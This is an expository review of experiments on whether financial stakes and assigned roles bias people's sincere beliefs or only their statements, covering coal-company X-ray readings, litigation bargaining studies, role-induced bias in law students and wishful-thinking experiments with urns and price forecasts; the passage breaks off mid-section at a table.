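# Experimental evidence that financial stakes bias sincere judgment

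## How a study can tell a biased belief from a lie

Economists, psychologists and medical researchers have studied whether financial stakes change what people believe or only what they say. A financial stake is money that a person gains or loses depending on which conclusion is true, or on which conclusion others accept. A sincere judgment is what a person believes when they have nothing to gain by saying otherwise. The people studied include negotiators, paid advisers, auditors, forensic experts, physicians and finance professionals. The same question arises for employees of AI companies who judge their own employer's safety record. People who profit from a conclusion often reach it, but they may do so for more than one reason.

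In the US federal programme that compensates coal miners for black lung disease, for example, a claim often depends on a chest X-ray, and the miner and the coal company can each hire a doctor to read it. For decades coal companies sent X-rays to Dr Paul Wheeler, a radiologist at Johns Hopkins University. Reporters at the Center for Public Integrity (2013), a nonprofit newsroom, reviewed more than 1,500 cases from 2000 onwards in which Wheeler had read at least one X-ray. He had never found the severe form of the disease, but other doctors looking at the same X-rays found it in 390 of those cases. In more than 100 cases where Wheeler gave negative readings, biopsies or autopsies provided undisputed evidence of black lung. Coal companies paid Johns Hopkins $750 for each X-ray he read, according to ABC News, the Center's partner in the investigation.

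A record like this has three possible explanations. Wheeler may have seen black lung and written something else because the client wanted it. Working for coal companies may have changed what he saw. Or he may have always held a strict view of the disease, and the companies' lawyers came to him because of it. Legal scholar Bernstein's *Expert Witnesses, Adversarial Bias, and the (Partial) Failure of the Daubert Revolution* (2007) lists the same three for paid experts in general: the conscious bias of "hired guns", the unconscious bias of other paid experts, and the selection bias created when lawyers shop for a witness.

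The evidence on Wheeler himself counts somewhat against lying. He defended his readings at length, and several of his critics told The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, that he seemed to believe in them wholeheartedly. While reporters watched, he looked at the government's reference films, which are meant to be classic examples of dust disease, and said that one more likely showed a fungal infection. No miner's claim depended on that answer, although by then he had a record to defend. None of this helps to choose between the other two explanations. The university said that none of the fees went directly to the doctors, so if the work shaped his view, loyalty to clients or to his unit may have mattered more than money. Johns Hopkins suspended the programme after the story appeared, and the Labor Department later told its officials to treat his readings with skepticism, the Center for Public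 Integrity reported.

Friedman, De and colleagues (2021), in *Association between Financial Conflicts of Interest and International Labor Office Classifications*, analysed 63,780 X-ray readings by 264 doctors in the same programme. Doctors who worked mostly for employers read 92.6% of films as negative, against 24.8% for doctors who worked mostly for miners. Selection alone could produce that gap. Doctors who had ever worked for an employer provide a more telling comparison. They read 77.2% of films as negative when theirs was the first reading in a claim, which the Labor Department pays for, and 90.2% when it was a later one. These results narrow the possible explanations but don't establish whether the doctors believed their readings.

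Even this comparison has weaknesses. It pools many doctors, and those who read mainly for employers may have done a larger share of the later readings than of the first ones. Law firms can also keep unwelcome readings out of the file. Dr Kim Adcock, a radiologist who reads for 26 firms, told The Hospitalist that some clients want a phone call before he writes up a positive film. If the 13-point shift is real, the doctors may have seen the films differently, or they may only have graded them differently.

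### The main terms

A person has a conflict of interest when they have a duty to judge or advise impartially but a personal interest in one answer. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a 2009 guide for medicine, defines a conflict as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence, and stresses that it exists whether or not anyone gives in to that influence. The guide also advises against investigating motives case by case, because outsiders can seldom establish them. This difficulty is a large part of why researchers run experiments.

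Self-serving bias is a systematic tilt of judgment towards what benefits the person judging. According to *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), it exists in a lawsuit when plaintiffs' expectations of the trial outcome are systematically higher than defendants'. Because people are hopeful for many reasons, one hopeful plaintiff isn't evidence of the bias, which is visible only as a gap between groups.

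Motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence in a way that favours the conclusion they want, can produce such a gap. But plaintiffs who had read only their own lawyer's papers would also expect too much, even if they reasoned without bias.

An allegiance effect is a bias towards the side that hired the person making the judgment, whether or not their pay depends on the answer. In *Unconscious Bias & Expert Witnesses*, Greiner quotes Professor Franklin Fisher's account of it. Fisher thought the main danger for a serious expert was a "growing involvement in the case and friendship with the attorneys", rather than an unscrupulous lawyer asking for a lie.

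### Motivated reasoning as an equation

Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, writes motivated reasoning as a small change to Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio + motive term

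The prior odds are what the person believed before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Bayes' rule uses only these two quantities. The motive term is φ × [m(true) − m(false)], where m is how attractive the person finds each answer and φ, which Thaler calls susceptibility, is how far that attraction sways them. For an unbiased reasoner, φ is zero and the term disappears. Anyone else reasons as if they had received an extra piece of evidence favoring the answer they find more attractive.

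The term can also be zero for a susceptible person who has no motive to favor a particular answer to the question. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler 2022) bases its experiments on this possibility. People who show no bias on one question may therefore still show it on another.

Suppose a doctor working for a coal company reads a miner's chest X-ray to judge the claim that the miner does not have black lung. The doctor starts with even odds, 1 to 1. The X-ray is three times as likely to look the way it does if the miner has the disease than if he doesn't, so the evidence is 3 to 1 against the claim. An unbiased doctor would end at odds of 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. A motive term that doubles the odds would raise them to 2 to 3, or 40%. In natural logarithms, the sum is 0 − 1.10 + 0.69 = −0.41, which also corresponds to 40%. A doctor working for the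 miner, with an equally strong motive in the other direction, would end at 1 to 6, or about 14%. The two doctors would sincerely hold beliefs 26 points apart about the same X-ray.

A motive biases judgment less when the evidence is strong. If the evidence were 99 to 1 against a claim, the unbiased answer would be 1%, and a motive that doubled the odds would raise it only to about 2%. A motive of a given strength therefore shifts judgment most when the evidence is nearly balanced.

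The example also shows why the three explanations are hard to separate. A doctor with no motive, who starts out thinking that a clear lung is twice as likely as a diseased one, sees the same film and also arrives at odds of 2 to 3, or 40%. A coal company's lawyers would look for a doctor like this. Another doctor might believe 25% but report 40%. Anyone who sees only the reported figure cannot tell these doctors from the motivated one. Thaler raises the same problem in politics, where Democrats and Republicans who read identical news and follow Bayes' rule can still disagree because their priors differed.

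### Five features that separate the explanations

If the researcher randomly assigns who gains from which answer, the groups start with the same priors on average. A later difference between them cannot be a selection effect, in which existing differences between people influence who takes on which stake. Babcock and colleagues randomly assigned business students to be plaintiff or defendant in a $100,000 accident case and gave both sides the same 27 pages of material.

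This is harder with working professionals, because lawyers seek out experts who will support their side, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* avoided this problem through deception. The study paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offender files, and led some to believe they were working for the defence and others for the prosecution.

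Random assignment does not separate lying from sincere bias. It also does not always isolate the effect of money, since a plaintiff also has a side to be on and an opponent to beat. The experiment in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) removes those other motives. Participants judge which of two urns a computer has picked, and in one block they earn more if it was urn X. They have no client, and their self-image does not depend on which urn was picked.

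Outside the laboratory, each side still chooses its own experts. Writing in the University of Chicago Law Review Dialogue, Robertson treats the choice of experts and how easily they are swayed once hired as separate problems, and proposes to address both by keeping experts from knowing which side is asking.

An accuracy payment is money for a correct estimate. It gives people a reason to report what they believe, and so rules out careless answers and lies that cost nothing to tell. But the amount people lose by misreporting can be too small to prevent other lies. Suppose an experimenter pays $3 × (1 − error²), a common type of rule, where the error is the gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 or 0). A doctor who believes 25% but reports 40% loses, on average, $3 × 0.15², or about 7 cents. The doctor could easily care more about looking consistent than about losing 7 cents.

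Payments can also distort answers in the other direction and hide a real bias. A cautious participant who will earn a bonus if urn X is correct might understate the chance of X, to collect something if they don't get the bonus.

When a payment for accuracy makes a bias shrink, people may have been lying before, or the payment may have changed what they believe. In the model in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021), people weigh the benefit of thinking that things are good against their motive to be accurate, so a larger reward for accuracy should move the belief itself closer to the truth. A payment would have no such effect in Thaler's *Fake News* model, where people do not choose their distortion for any purpose. A bias that survives a meaningful accuracy payment is fairly good evidence of sincerity, but one that disappears is much harder to interpret.

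A private report is an estimate that only the experimenter sees. Inflating it cannot frighten an opponent or persuade a client, which removes the most obvious reason to lie. The experimenter is still an audience, though, and Babcock and colleagues acknowledge possible demand effects, in which participants pick up on what the researcher seems to expect. Someone who is about to argue a case in public may also prefer to keep playing that role in private.

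Some researchers tell one group about the stake before it sees the evidence and another group only afterwards. Participants in either group can lie equally well about their final answer, but the stake can distort how they weigh the evidence only if they know, while reading it, which answer pays. A larger bias in the group that learned first therefore points to motivated reasoning. Both the negotiation and the adviser experiments rely on this comparison.

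A bias that appears even when people learn their stake last need not be a lie, because people can reinterpret what they remember. Thaler also mentions a rival model, by Mayraz, in which the motive shifts people's prior beliefs but doesn't affect how they update them. If this model is right, the order should matter less.

A study can also examine the choices people make for themselves. An adviser who recommends a product for the commission, while knowing that it is worse, should avoid it when spending their own money, whereas one who has come to believe the pitch should buy it. The sums involved can be far larger than any accuracy payment an experimenter could afford. But personal choices reflect tastes and appetite for risk as well as beliefs. Advisers may also buy what they recommended to avoid admitting to themselves that their advice was bad. Outside an experiment, these choices also don't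 show where a belief came from, since a fund manager who always liked technology shares may own the same portfolio as one who came to like them because of the job.

### Beliefs, statements and conduct

How these features matter depends on whether a study measures belief (what someone thinks is true), statements (what they tell others) or conduct (what they do). Even one person's statements can differ widely, as Wheeler's readings show. In the comments on his X-ray forms, he often wrote that black lung was possible but unlikely, yet he graded the same forms negative. The Center for Public Integrity explained that judges gave the grade the most weight when they compared doctors. Under oath, he sometimes went further and ruled the disease out completely. He also kept passing the government's certification exam, which a doctor who graded the reference films as negative would very likely fail,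 so he evidently knew what the standard required, whether or not he agreed with it.

Studies of negotiators and of urn guesses come closest to measuring belief, because participants give a probability or an estimate and are paid for accuracy. Studies of auditors and forensic experts mostly measure statements, such as an opinion on a set of accounts or a risk score for an offender. Research on physicians and on investors' own portfolios measures conduct, which has the most direct consequences but is the furthest from belief. If a doctor prescribes more of a company's drug after taking its money, the prescriptions alone can't show whether the doctor has come to think better of the drug or is returning a favour.

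## Negotiation experiments in which each side predicts the judge

Research on self-serving bias in negotiation builds on earlier work about fairness. In 1979 the psychologists Messick and Sentis asked people to name fair pay for ten hours' work when someone else had received $25 for seven hours at the same task. The average answer was $35.24 among people who imagined having done the ten hours themselves, and $30.29 when the ten hours were another person's.

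Both answers can be defended on principle. Paying the same hourly rate would give $35.71 for ten hours, while paying both people equally would give $25. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, relay a suggestion from Messick and Sentis that people who put in less work tend to favour equal pay, and people who put in more tend to favour proportional pay. Someone can therefore bias their answer without lying, by favouring the principle that suits them. But this was a questionnaire about an imaginary situation, and a question about fairness has no correct answer that an experimenter could pay people to give.

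Thompson and Loewenstein had 21 pairs of business students negotiate wages, with one student in each pair representing the union and the other the management of a small steel firm. Both sides read the same five-page description. Before bargaining, each student wrote down a fair wage "from the vantage point of a neutral third party" on a sheet that the other side was not to see. The union's answers averaged $10.61 and management's $10.46. The 15-cent difference was worth $600,000 to the union under the rules of the game, and pairs whose answers were further apart had longer strikes. In a second experiment, giving the students more background information about the dispute increased the bias. Each side also remembered more of the facts that favoured it.

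The sheet was a private report, but students had no reward for answering it accurately. The question was also a poor test of belief, because a fair wage is partly a matter of values and so has no single correct answer.

### The motorcycle case

In *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (1993), Loewenstein, Issacharoff, Camerer and Babcock asked people to predict a judge's decision, using a file condensed from a real Texas lawsuit. A motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000 after a collision at an intersection with poor sight lines. Nobody saw the impact. The driver admits to drinking earlier in the day, but the evidence conflicts on whether he was impaired. The motorcyclist may also have been careless, and under Texas law he gets nothing if his negligence was greater than the driver's. The researchers wanted an ambiguous case because they expected it to leave more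 room for bias.

Researchers randomly assigned 80 undergraduates and 80 law students to be plaintiff or defendant. Every student read the same case file, guessed how much a judge who had read it had awarded the plaintiff, and named a fair settlement. A guess close enough to the award earned a bonus of up to $1.

The pairs then bargained under rules that Autor (2006) describes in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, a set of lecture slides, as the team used them in 1995. The defendant started with $10, and every $10,000 in the case was worth $1, so a $40,000 settlement gave the plaintiff $4 and left the defendant with $6. Both sides submitted simultaneous offers every five minutes for half an hour. If the offers overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint. If they didn't, each side paid $5,000 in legal fees. If a pair never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 took effect and each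 side owed $25,000 in fees.

Under these rules, failing to settle left the plaintiff with $5,560 and cost the defendant $55,560, so an immediate settlement for any amount in between would have made both better off.

In the 1993 experiment, the plaintiffs' predictions of the award were on average $14,527 higher than the defendants', and the settlements they considered fair were $17,709 higher. Stark and Milyavsky, who later ran their own version of the experiment, report these figures in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (2019). They also report that no judge had ruled on the file. An expert with experience of civil litigation had read it and put a value on the case. This matters little for the result, because the researchers were comparing the two sides with each other rather than with a correct value. Because roles were random, a systematic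 gap means that the role moved at least one side's predictions, but it can't show whether the plaintiffs, the defendants or both were too hopeful.

The participants had little reason to lie about their guesses, since the guesses had no effect on the bargaining and a dollar was worth as much as $10,000 of settlement money. A plaintiff who privately expected $25,000 but wrote $40,000 would have given up a good chance of the bonus for nothing. Still, the bonus was small enough that some participants might have given it up to stay in role.

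### Why optimism leads to failed settlements

Loewenstein and his colleagues also found that pairs with a larger gap took longer to settle and more often failed to settle at all. Some arithmetic explains part of this. Let P be the award that the plaintiff expects, D the award that the defendant expects, and c the legal fees that each side can still avoid by settling. If both care only about their expected money, the plaintiff will accept anything above P − c and the defendant will pay anything up to D + c. A deal is possible when

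P − D < 2c

At the start, c is $25,000, so the two sides could disagree by almost $50,000 and still find a settlement that both prefer to a ruling by the judge. The average gap in 1993 was far smaller. But c shrinks with every round of fees, so a gap that leaves room for a settlement in the first five minutes can prevent one by the last five.

Views of fairness probably also prevented some settlements. Loewenstein told Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* that people are often willing to take a loss rather than accept a payoff they see as unfair. A plaintiff who felt this way could turn down $25,000 even while expecting the judge to award less.

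However, the link between the gap in the two sides' predictions and their failure to settle was only a correlation. Stubborn people might both overrate their case and refuse reasonable offers, so stubbornness rather than biased prediction might have kept them from settling.

### Learning the role after reading the file

The same four researchers addressed this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). According to Autor, some pairs learned their roles before reading the file and predicting the judge's decision. Other pairs learned their roles afterwards, just before bargaining. Stubborn people were equally likely to be in either group.

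Pairs who learned their roles late settled more often than pairs who learned them early. They also showed no self-serving gap in their predictions, but this was almost guaranteed, since they had no side to favour when they made them. The settlements are stronger evidence, because both groups had the same reasons to bluff once bargaining started, so the difference must come from what happened before it. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, a review of this work, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) conclude that the bias results from selective evaluation of information.

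The late group had also written down a neutral estimate before learning their roles, and the researchers expected people to find it harder to change an unbiased estimate than to read the evidence in a biased way. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from committing to a number rather than from reading with an open mind.

In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles before reading again settled less often, but the effect was substantially smaller than in the original. A Bayesian analysis comparing a model with an effect to a model without one gave most of the credibility to the model without one. Hippel and Hoeppner attribute this result to the effect being small in a tightly controlled setting, and they consider the replication a success.

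That verdict is generous, because although the direction matches, the new data alone give little reason to be confident that the order matters for settlement. Hippel and Hoeppner also found that self-serving weights on the legal arguments statistically accounted for the whole effect of knowing one's role, which fits the idea that the bias enters during reading. In the original design, though, participants rated the arguments after the negotiation. If the replication did the same, a bitter failure to settle could have shaped the ratings, rather than biased views of the arguments causing the failure.

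### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

If people overlook the evidence against their side while reading, making them look at it should reduce their bias. Babcock and colleagues tested this in 1997 with 49 pairs of business students whose course grades depended on how well they did. In 23 pairs, both students had to list the weaknesses in their own case after reading the file and before predicting the award. The other 26 pairs predicted the award without making a list.

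The gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' predictions was $21,783 without the list and $4,676 with it. Nine of the 26 pairs without a list failed to settle (35%), compared with one of the 23 pairs who made lists (4%). Listing also cut average legal costs from $27,308 to $13,478.

The large drop suggests that the students' predictions were sincere. A plaintiff who already knew that the case was weak, and was merely writing down a high number, would learn nothing from listing its weaknesses. The drop makes more sense if the students hadn't thought much about those weaknesses.

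The experiment was small, however, and judging by the published standard errors, the true reduction in the gap could be anywhere from about $3,000 to $31,000. Besides asking for a list, the instructions told plaintiffs that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect, and told defendants the reverse, which strongly hinted at which way to move their guesses. Stark and Milyavsky, who had the original materials, report that the prompt also described the bias and gave its typical size, $20,000.

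The warning alone doesn't seem to explain the result. In earlier research by the same team, telling people about the bias changed neither its size nor the settlement rate. Those who were told expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

Stark and Milyavsky tested the remedy on a larger scale, with 468 students from 12 US law schools. They raised all the sums in the case by half, cast the students as the parties' lawyers instead of the parties, and offered gift cards of $50 or $100 for the ten predictions closest to the award. They also removed a sentence from the prompt because they considered it too suggestive. The table compares the experiments and also gives each gap as a share of the "judge's" award.

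| Experiment | Participants | Gap in predicted award | Gap in fair settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Self-Serving Assessments* (1993) | 160 students | $14,527 (48%) | $17,709 (58%) |
| Babcock and colleagues, no list | 26 pairs | $21,783 (71%) | not reported |
| Babcock and colleagues, with list | 23 pairs | $4,676 (15%) | not reported |
| Stark and Milyavsky, no list | 232 students | $8,172 (18%) | $16,351 (36%) |
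| Stark and Milyavsky, with list | 236 students | −$3,065 (−7%) | $15,684 (34%) |

Among students who did not first list the weaknesses in their own client's case, the gap between the two sides' predictions was much smaller than in the earlier experiments and only marginally significant (p = 0.07). Students who made the list predicted the judge without bias, and the gap disappeared. The gap between what the two sides considered a fair settlement was highly significant, and it barely changed when students made the list, because they still thought their client deserved more.

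The students may have had two biases, one in predicting the judge's decision and another in judging what was fair. People can correct the first when something makes them look at the other side's evidence, but the second is harder to correct. The experiment can't fully separate the two, because the students could win a prize for a good prediction but not for a good answer about fairness.

Stark and Milyavsky also measured each student's need for cognitive closure, a preference for any definite answer over ambiguity. Students with a stronger need for closure were more biased, and only the 14% with the highest scores showed a significant bias in predicting the award. They responded to the list about as well as everyone else.

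### Working negotiators and lawyers

In *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996) looked for the same bias in professionals with careers at stake, rather than students playing for a few dollars or a grade. They studied pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, where negotiators argue about what teachers earn in "comparable" districts and no official list settles which districts those are. The researchers surveyed union leaders and school board presidents and matched their answers to field data. Districts that unions considered comparable paid higher salaries than those school boards named. Strikes were also more common where the two sides' lists differed more in pay.

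This shows that the pattern exists outside the laboratory, but it is weaker evidence about belief than the experiments are. A shrewd union leader would name well-paid districts in bargaining, and some may have given the survey the same answer they gave the school board. Autor lists this among the study's limits, along with the possibility that a third factor drives both the lists and the strikes. A long history of bad labour relations, for example, might lead to both. It is also unclear whether money motivated both sides, since a school board president doesn't personally keep what the district saves on salaries.

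Lawyers are a more direct test, because predicting courts is part of their job. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010) asked practising litigators to set a minimum goal for a real pending case and estimate the probability of achieving it. The lawyers were overconfident, and asking them to consider the weaknesses in their case did not reduce their overconfidence. The researchers suggested that people more deeply invested in a real case may be harder to correct. But these lawyers had chosen their clients, or at least their side of the profession, so selection could explain some of their optimism. A minimum goal is also partly an ambition, which makes it a poor measure of belief.

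Another study compared the verdicts in about 2,000 California civil trials with the settlement offers that the parties had turned down. Plaintiffs did worse at trial than the offer 61% of the time, and defendants did worse 24% of the time, but the average mistake cost defendants $1,140,000 and plaintiffs $43,100. A lawyer's years of experience made no difference. These numbers overstate how biased litigants are in general, because cases go to trial largely when somebody has been too hopeful. Even if everyone's errors were random, optimists would be overrepresented in the cases that failed to settle.

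Experience may even increase the bias. In *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995), the only participants who were too optimistic about the outcome were those playing a role in which they had extensive experience. People may learn to see cases from one side after working on that side for years, or people who already see cases that way may choose those jobs.

In *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) assigned roles by chance or alphabetical order, so participants could not choose their side. In classes at two leading US law schools, 391 students staged a mock Supreme Court argument in an insider-trading case, acting as lawyers for the government, lawyers for the defendant or justices. In most of the classes, students learned their role and read a short summary no more than half an hour before a ten-minute argument. Afterwards they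 predicted the winner in an anonymous survey. Half of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with 20% of the defendant's lawyers and 40% of the justices.

In the last two semesters, a randomly chosen half of the students first saw a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers. The gap was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Students who had known their role for five days were no more biased than students who had known it for half an hour.

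### Is it the money or the side?

Nobody in Spamann's classes earned anything by winning the argument. If arguing a side can by itself produce a 30-point gap, the money might not have caused any of the gap between plaintiffs and defendants in the motorcycle experiments.

Spamann's students were not paid for accuracy either, so some of them may have answered out of habit or team spirit. Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, ruled out that explanation. They asked 149 students in Bonn to act as interns for the prosecution or the defence in a theft case and to spend 20 minutes outlining a pleading. After that, the students had no further work to do for their side and no negotiation ahead. They only had to say how a real German court had decided the case, and they earned €5 if they were correct.

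Of the prosecution's interns, 64% predicted a conviction, compared with 50% of the defence's. The prosecution's interns also put the probability that the man was guilty at 66% on average, compared with 50% for the defence's. Engel and Glöckner repeated the experiment with 92 new students and a €100 prize, paid to one in ten of those who were right. The gap in predicted convictions was 16 points, about the same as before, but with fewer people it was only marginally significant.

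They also measured how the students' view of the evidence changed. Before taking on a role, each student had rated the same kinds of clue in unrelated everyday stories, such as how far to trust a witness who is 95% certain. By the end, the prosecution's interns gave much less weight to clues that pointed to innocence, and the defence's interns gave less weight to clues that pointed to guilt. Neither group gave much more weight to the evidence on its own side. These shifts accounted for the whole effect of the role on predictions, and which pages the students chose to reread accounted for none of it.

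Engel and Glöckner think this bias arises without any wish to reach a particular answer. In their view, anyone who builds a coherent story out of mixed evidence will play down the pieces that don't fit, and the role only determines which story they build. Spamann prefers the neutral term "role-induced bias" because the bias persists after any motive for it is gone. But a motive could have distorted the students' view of the evidence earlier, while they were drafting their pleadings, and the distortion could have lasted. Simon, Stenstrom and Read, whose work Engel and Glöckner describe, told participants to investigate a university cheating case fairly and objectively on behalf of one side. The participants came to want their side to win anyway, and those who wanted it more were more biased.

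An allegiance effect can arise with no financial stake. It also seems sincere, at least in the sense that it persists when people earn more by being honest. Students who took longer over their prediction showed no significant bias in either of the first two experiments, but Engel and Glöckner leave open whether thinking longer removed the bias or less biased people took more time.

Comparing these studies does not isolate the effect of money. The gap in predicted awards was 0.42 standard deviations in 1993 and 0.76 among the 1997 pairs without a list, when participants gained from a good settlement. It was only 0.24 for Stark and Milyavsky's students, who received nothing for helping their client. But those students also worked online without supervision and could win much larger prizes for accuracy, and either change could have altered the gap. On the question of a fair settlement, where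 accuracy earned nothing in either experiment, the gap was almost the same when pay depended on the settlement (0.53) as when it did not (0.49). To measure the effect of money on its own, researchers have to give people a financial stake but no side to argue, or vary their pay while keeping their role fixed.

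## Experiments that attach money to an outcome and measure belief

Economists have also run experiments in which people have a financial stake but no side to argue. Participants earn more if one outcome turns out to be true, but they cannot influence the outcome, and it usually has nothing to do with their abilities or values. They report their estimates privately and receive payments for accuracy. If their estimates still lean towards the outcome that pays more, money alone can bias belief. Some of these experiments have found this bias, but other equally careful ones have not.

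### Forecasting a price and recognising a pattern

In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict the price on a later day. The students were "Farmers", who would sell wheat at that day's price, in half the sessions and "Bakers", who would have to buy it, in the other half. Prices ranged from £4,000 to £16,000, and in most sessions each £1,000 of profit earned a student £1 in real money. An accurate prediction earned a bonus of up to £1, £2 or £5, depending on the session.

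Farmers predicted prices £452 higher on average than Bakers did (p = 0.0002), a modest gap of less than 4% of the price range. In the motorcycle experiments, plaintiffs may have remembered their own side's arguments best because they were about to use them. Farmers and Bakers had nothing to prepare for, so this can't explain their predictions.

Some cautious students probably hedged by shifting their reported guesses away from the prices that would earn them more, which made the measured gap smaller than the gap in their beliefs. After the experiment, 13 students admitted that they had not always reported their best guess, and Mayraz left them out of the main analysis. Including them reduces the gap to £390. The screen layout may also have made the measured gap smaller. An arrow on the Farmers' charts marked £4,000, their production cost, while one on the Bakers' charts marked £16,000, the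 price of their bread. If students anchored on these numbers, Farmers would have guessed lower and Bakers higher.

The gap was £628 among the more confident students and £276 among the less confident, and it was about twice as large among students who believed that financial prices are predictable than among those who did not. Neither difference was significant at the usual 5% level, but both count against the possibility that the gap arose because students who thought the task was impossible named a price they liked.

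Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, looked for a similar bias in what people see. Across four experiments, 1,116 participants looked at a pattern on a screen and earned a bonus for correctly identifying which of two types it was. One type was harmless. The other carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock (in the first experiment) or a loss of money (in the other three) within the next eight seconds. Participants' answers did not affect whether the shock or loss came.

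In all four experiments, participants were less accurate when the pattern was the threatening type. The researchers ruled out the possibilities that participants thought their answer controlled the outcome or that fear made them answer at random. The bias was fairly stable within each person, although some people instead saw threats too readily. Larger losses made participants more anxious but not more biased.

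The 2022 version covers only shocks and losses. According to Qiao, the version published in 2024 reports wishful thinking about losses but not gains.

### Responding to good and bad financial news

Barron (2021), in *Belief updating*, told participants all the odds, which removed the room for interpretation that a chart or a blurred pattern leaves. A computer picked one of two urns, one with five blue balls and three red, the other with three blue and five red. The 222 participants, in London and Berlin, knew the exact chance that it had picked the mostly blue urn. This chance varied from one in six to five in six. They then saw five draws from the chosen urn and estimated the chance again after each. Some participants earned £10 if the urn was the mostly blue one and 10p if it wasn't. Others earned 10p either way.

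For people with the £10 stake, a blue ball was good news and a red ball was bad news. They gave the two about equal weight, and on average their beliefs moved roughly in line with Bayes' rule. Barron also directly compared the beliefs of people who had started with equivalent odds and seen an equally informative ball. None of the 45 comparisons was significant. Estimates for individual participants gave no sign of a sizeable group of either optimists or pessimists whose biases could have cancelled out in the average.

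Participants did hedge. Barron presented the £10 stake in two ways, and participants reported lower probabilities for the urn that paid when the payment table made the opportunity to hedge easy to see. To correct for this, Barron asked each participant to report 20 probabilities that they could work out exactly, and used the errors to adjust their other answers. This correction could also remove some real wishful thinking if participants inflated even those known probabilities because the outcome paid. However, the results on good and bad news were similar with and without the correction.

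Coutts (2018), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, used a larger stake and a wider range of questions. At New York University, 326 students estimated the chances of four events. Two were dice rolls, one was whether they had correctly guessed the temperature on a past day, and one was whether they had scored in the top 15% on a quiz. Some students judged another person's quiz score instead. For each event, students drew a token from a bag, which gave them a 50% chance of getting an $80 stake in it. After their first estimate, they received three hints, each with a two-thirds chance of being true, and revised their estimate after each one. Coutts paid out either the stake or the accuracy payment, never both, so hedging had no benefit.

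Students with a stake, in money or in their own quiz score, gave "yes" hints 59% of the weight that Bayes' rule requires and "no" hints 78%. Students with no stake showed almost the same pattern, at 58% and 81%, so having a stake does not explain why "no" hints got more weight. Without that comparison, researchers could easily have attributed the difference to pessimism among people with something to gain. Coutts suggests that it arose partly because "no" hints were more common.

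These results rule out a large effect of stakes on how people respond to news, but not a small one. Judging by the published standard errors, a stake could have raised a student's belief after one piece of good news by as much as about 2.5 percentage points without Coutts detecting it.

### Paying more for accuracy

In optimal expectations, a theory by the economists Brunnermeier and Parker, people trade the pleasure of optimism against the cost of mistakes. Mayraz worked out what it predicts for the wheat experiment:

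gap between Farmers and Bakers = 2 × w × κσ² / α

Here κ is how much a student earns for each pound the price moves in their favour, σ² is the variance of their uncertainty about the price, and α is the size of the accuracy bonus. The weight w measures how much they care about pleasant anticipation compared with the money they finally receive. The 2 is there because Farmers and Bakers err in opposite directions.

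Mayraz's own theory treats wishful thinking as a flaw in how people form beliefs rather than a choice. It predicts

gap between Farmers and Bakers = 2 × ψ × κσ²

where ψ is how optimistic people are on average. Both theories say that the gap should grow with the stake and with uncertainty. They disagree about the accuracy bonus, which appears only in the first equation. If optimal expectations is right, raising the bonus from £1 to £5 should cut the gap to a fifth.

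The gap was £298 with the £1 bonus, about £560 with the £2 bonus and £645 with the £5 bonus. Chance could explain the increase, but a statistical test rejects the predicted fall (p = 0.014). The result is also some evidence that the forecasts were sincere.

Engelmann and colleagues varied their accuracy bonus by a factor of up to 200. In the first three experiments, a larger bonus made people take longer and report concentrating harder, but it didn't make them more accurate or less biased. Extra effort couldn't make the patterns in those experiments clearer. In the fourth, participants had as much time as they liked and could find the right answer by counting. About 40% of them counted more often when the bonus was larger, and these participants became more accurate and less biased. Paying for accuracy seems to help when it leads people to collect better evidence, but it doesn't make them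 interpret the same evidence more honestly.

Coutts's students also gave estimates before they received any hints. In a separate paper, *Testing models of belief bias*, Coutts (2019) reports that these starting estimates were too optimistic and that higher accuracy payments raised them further, often away from the truth. Coutts interpreted this in a 2015 draft as support for a theory in which the mental cost of distorting reality limits optimism, but concluded in the published version that such theories fail to explain how beliefs respond to money. Engelmann and colleagues note that Coutts found the optimism in only one of three tasks.

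### Choosing between two explanations of the same evidence

Barron's participants had only one way to interpret a blue ball. Qiao gave participants two conflicting ways to interpret each ball, while still telling them all the odds. The computer first picks urn X or urn Y, then tosses a coin to decide whether to use the version of that urn on cart A or the one on cart B. Participants see the colour of one ball but don't learn which cart it came from. In one problem, each urn holds 20 balls and the purple ones are divided like this:

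| | Purple balls in urn X | Purple balls in urn Y | Total on the cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart A | 14 | 5 | 19 |
| Cart B | 7 | 17 | 24 |

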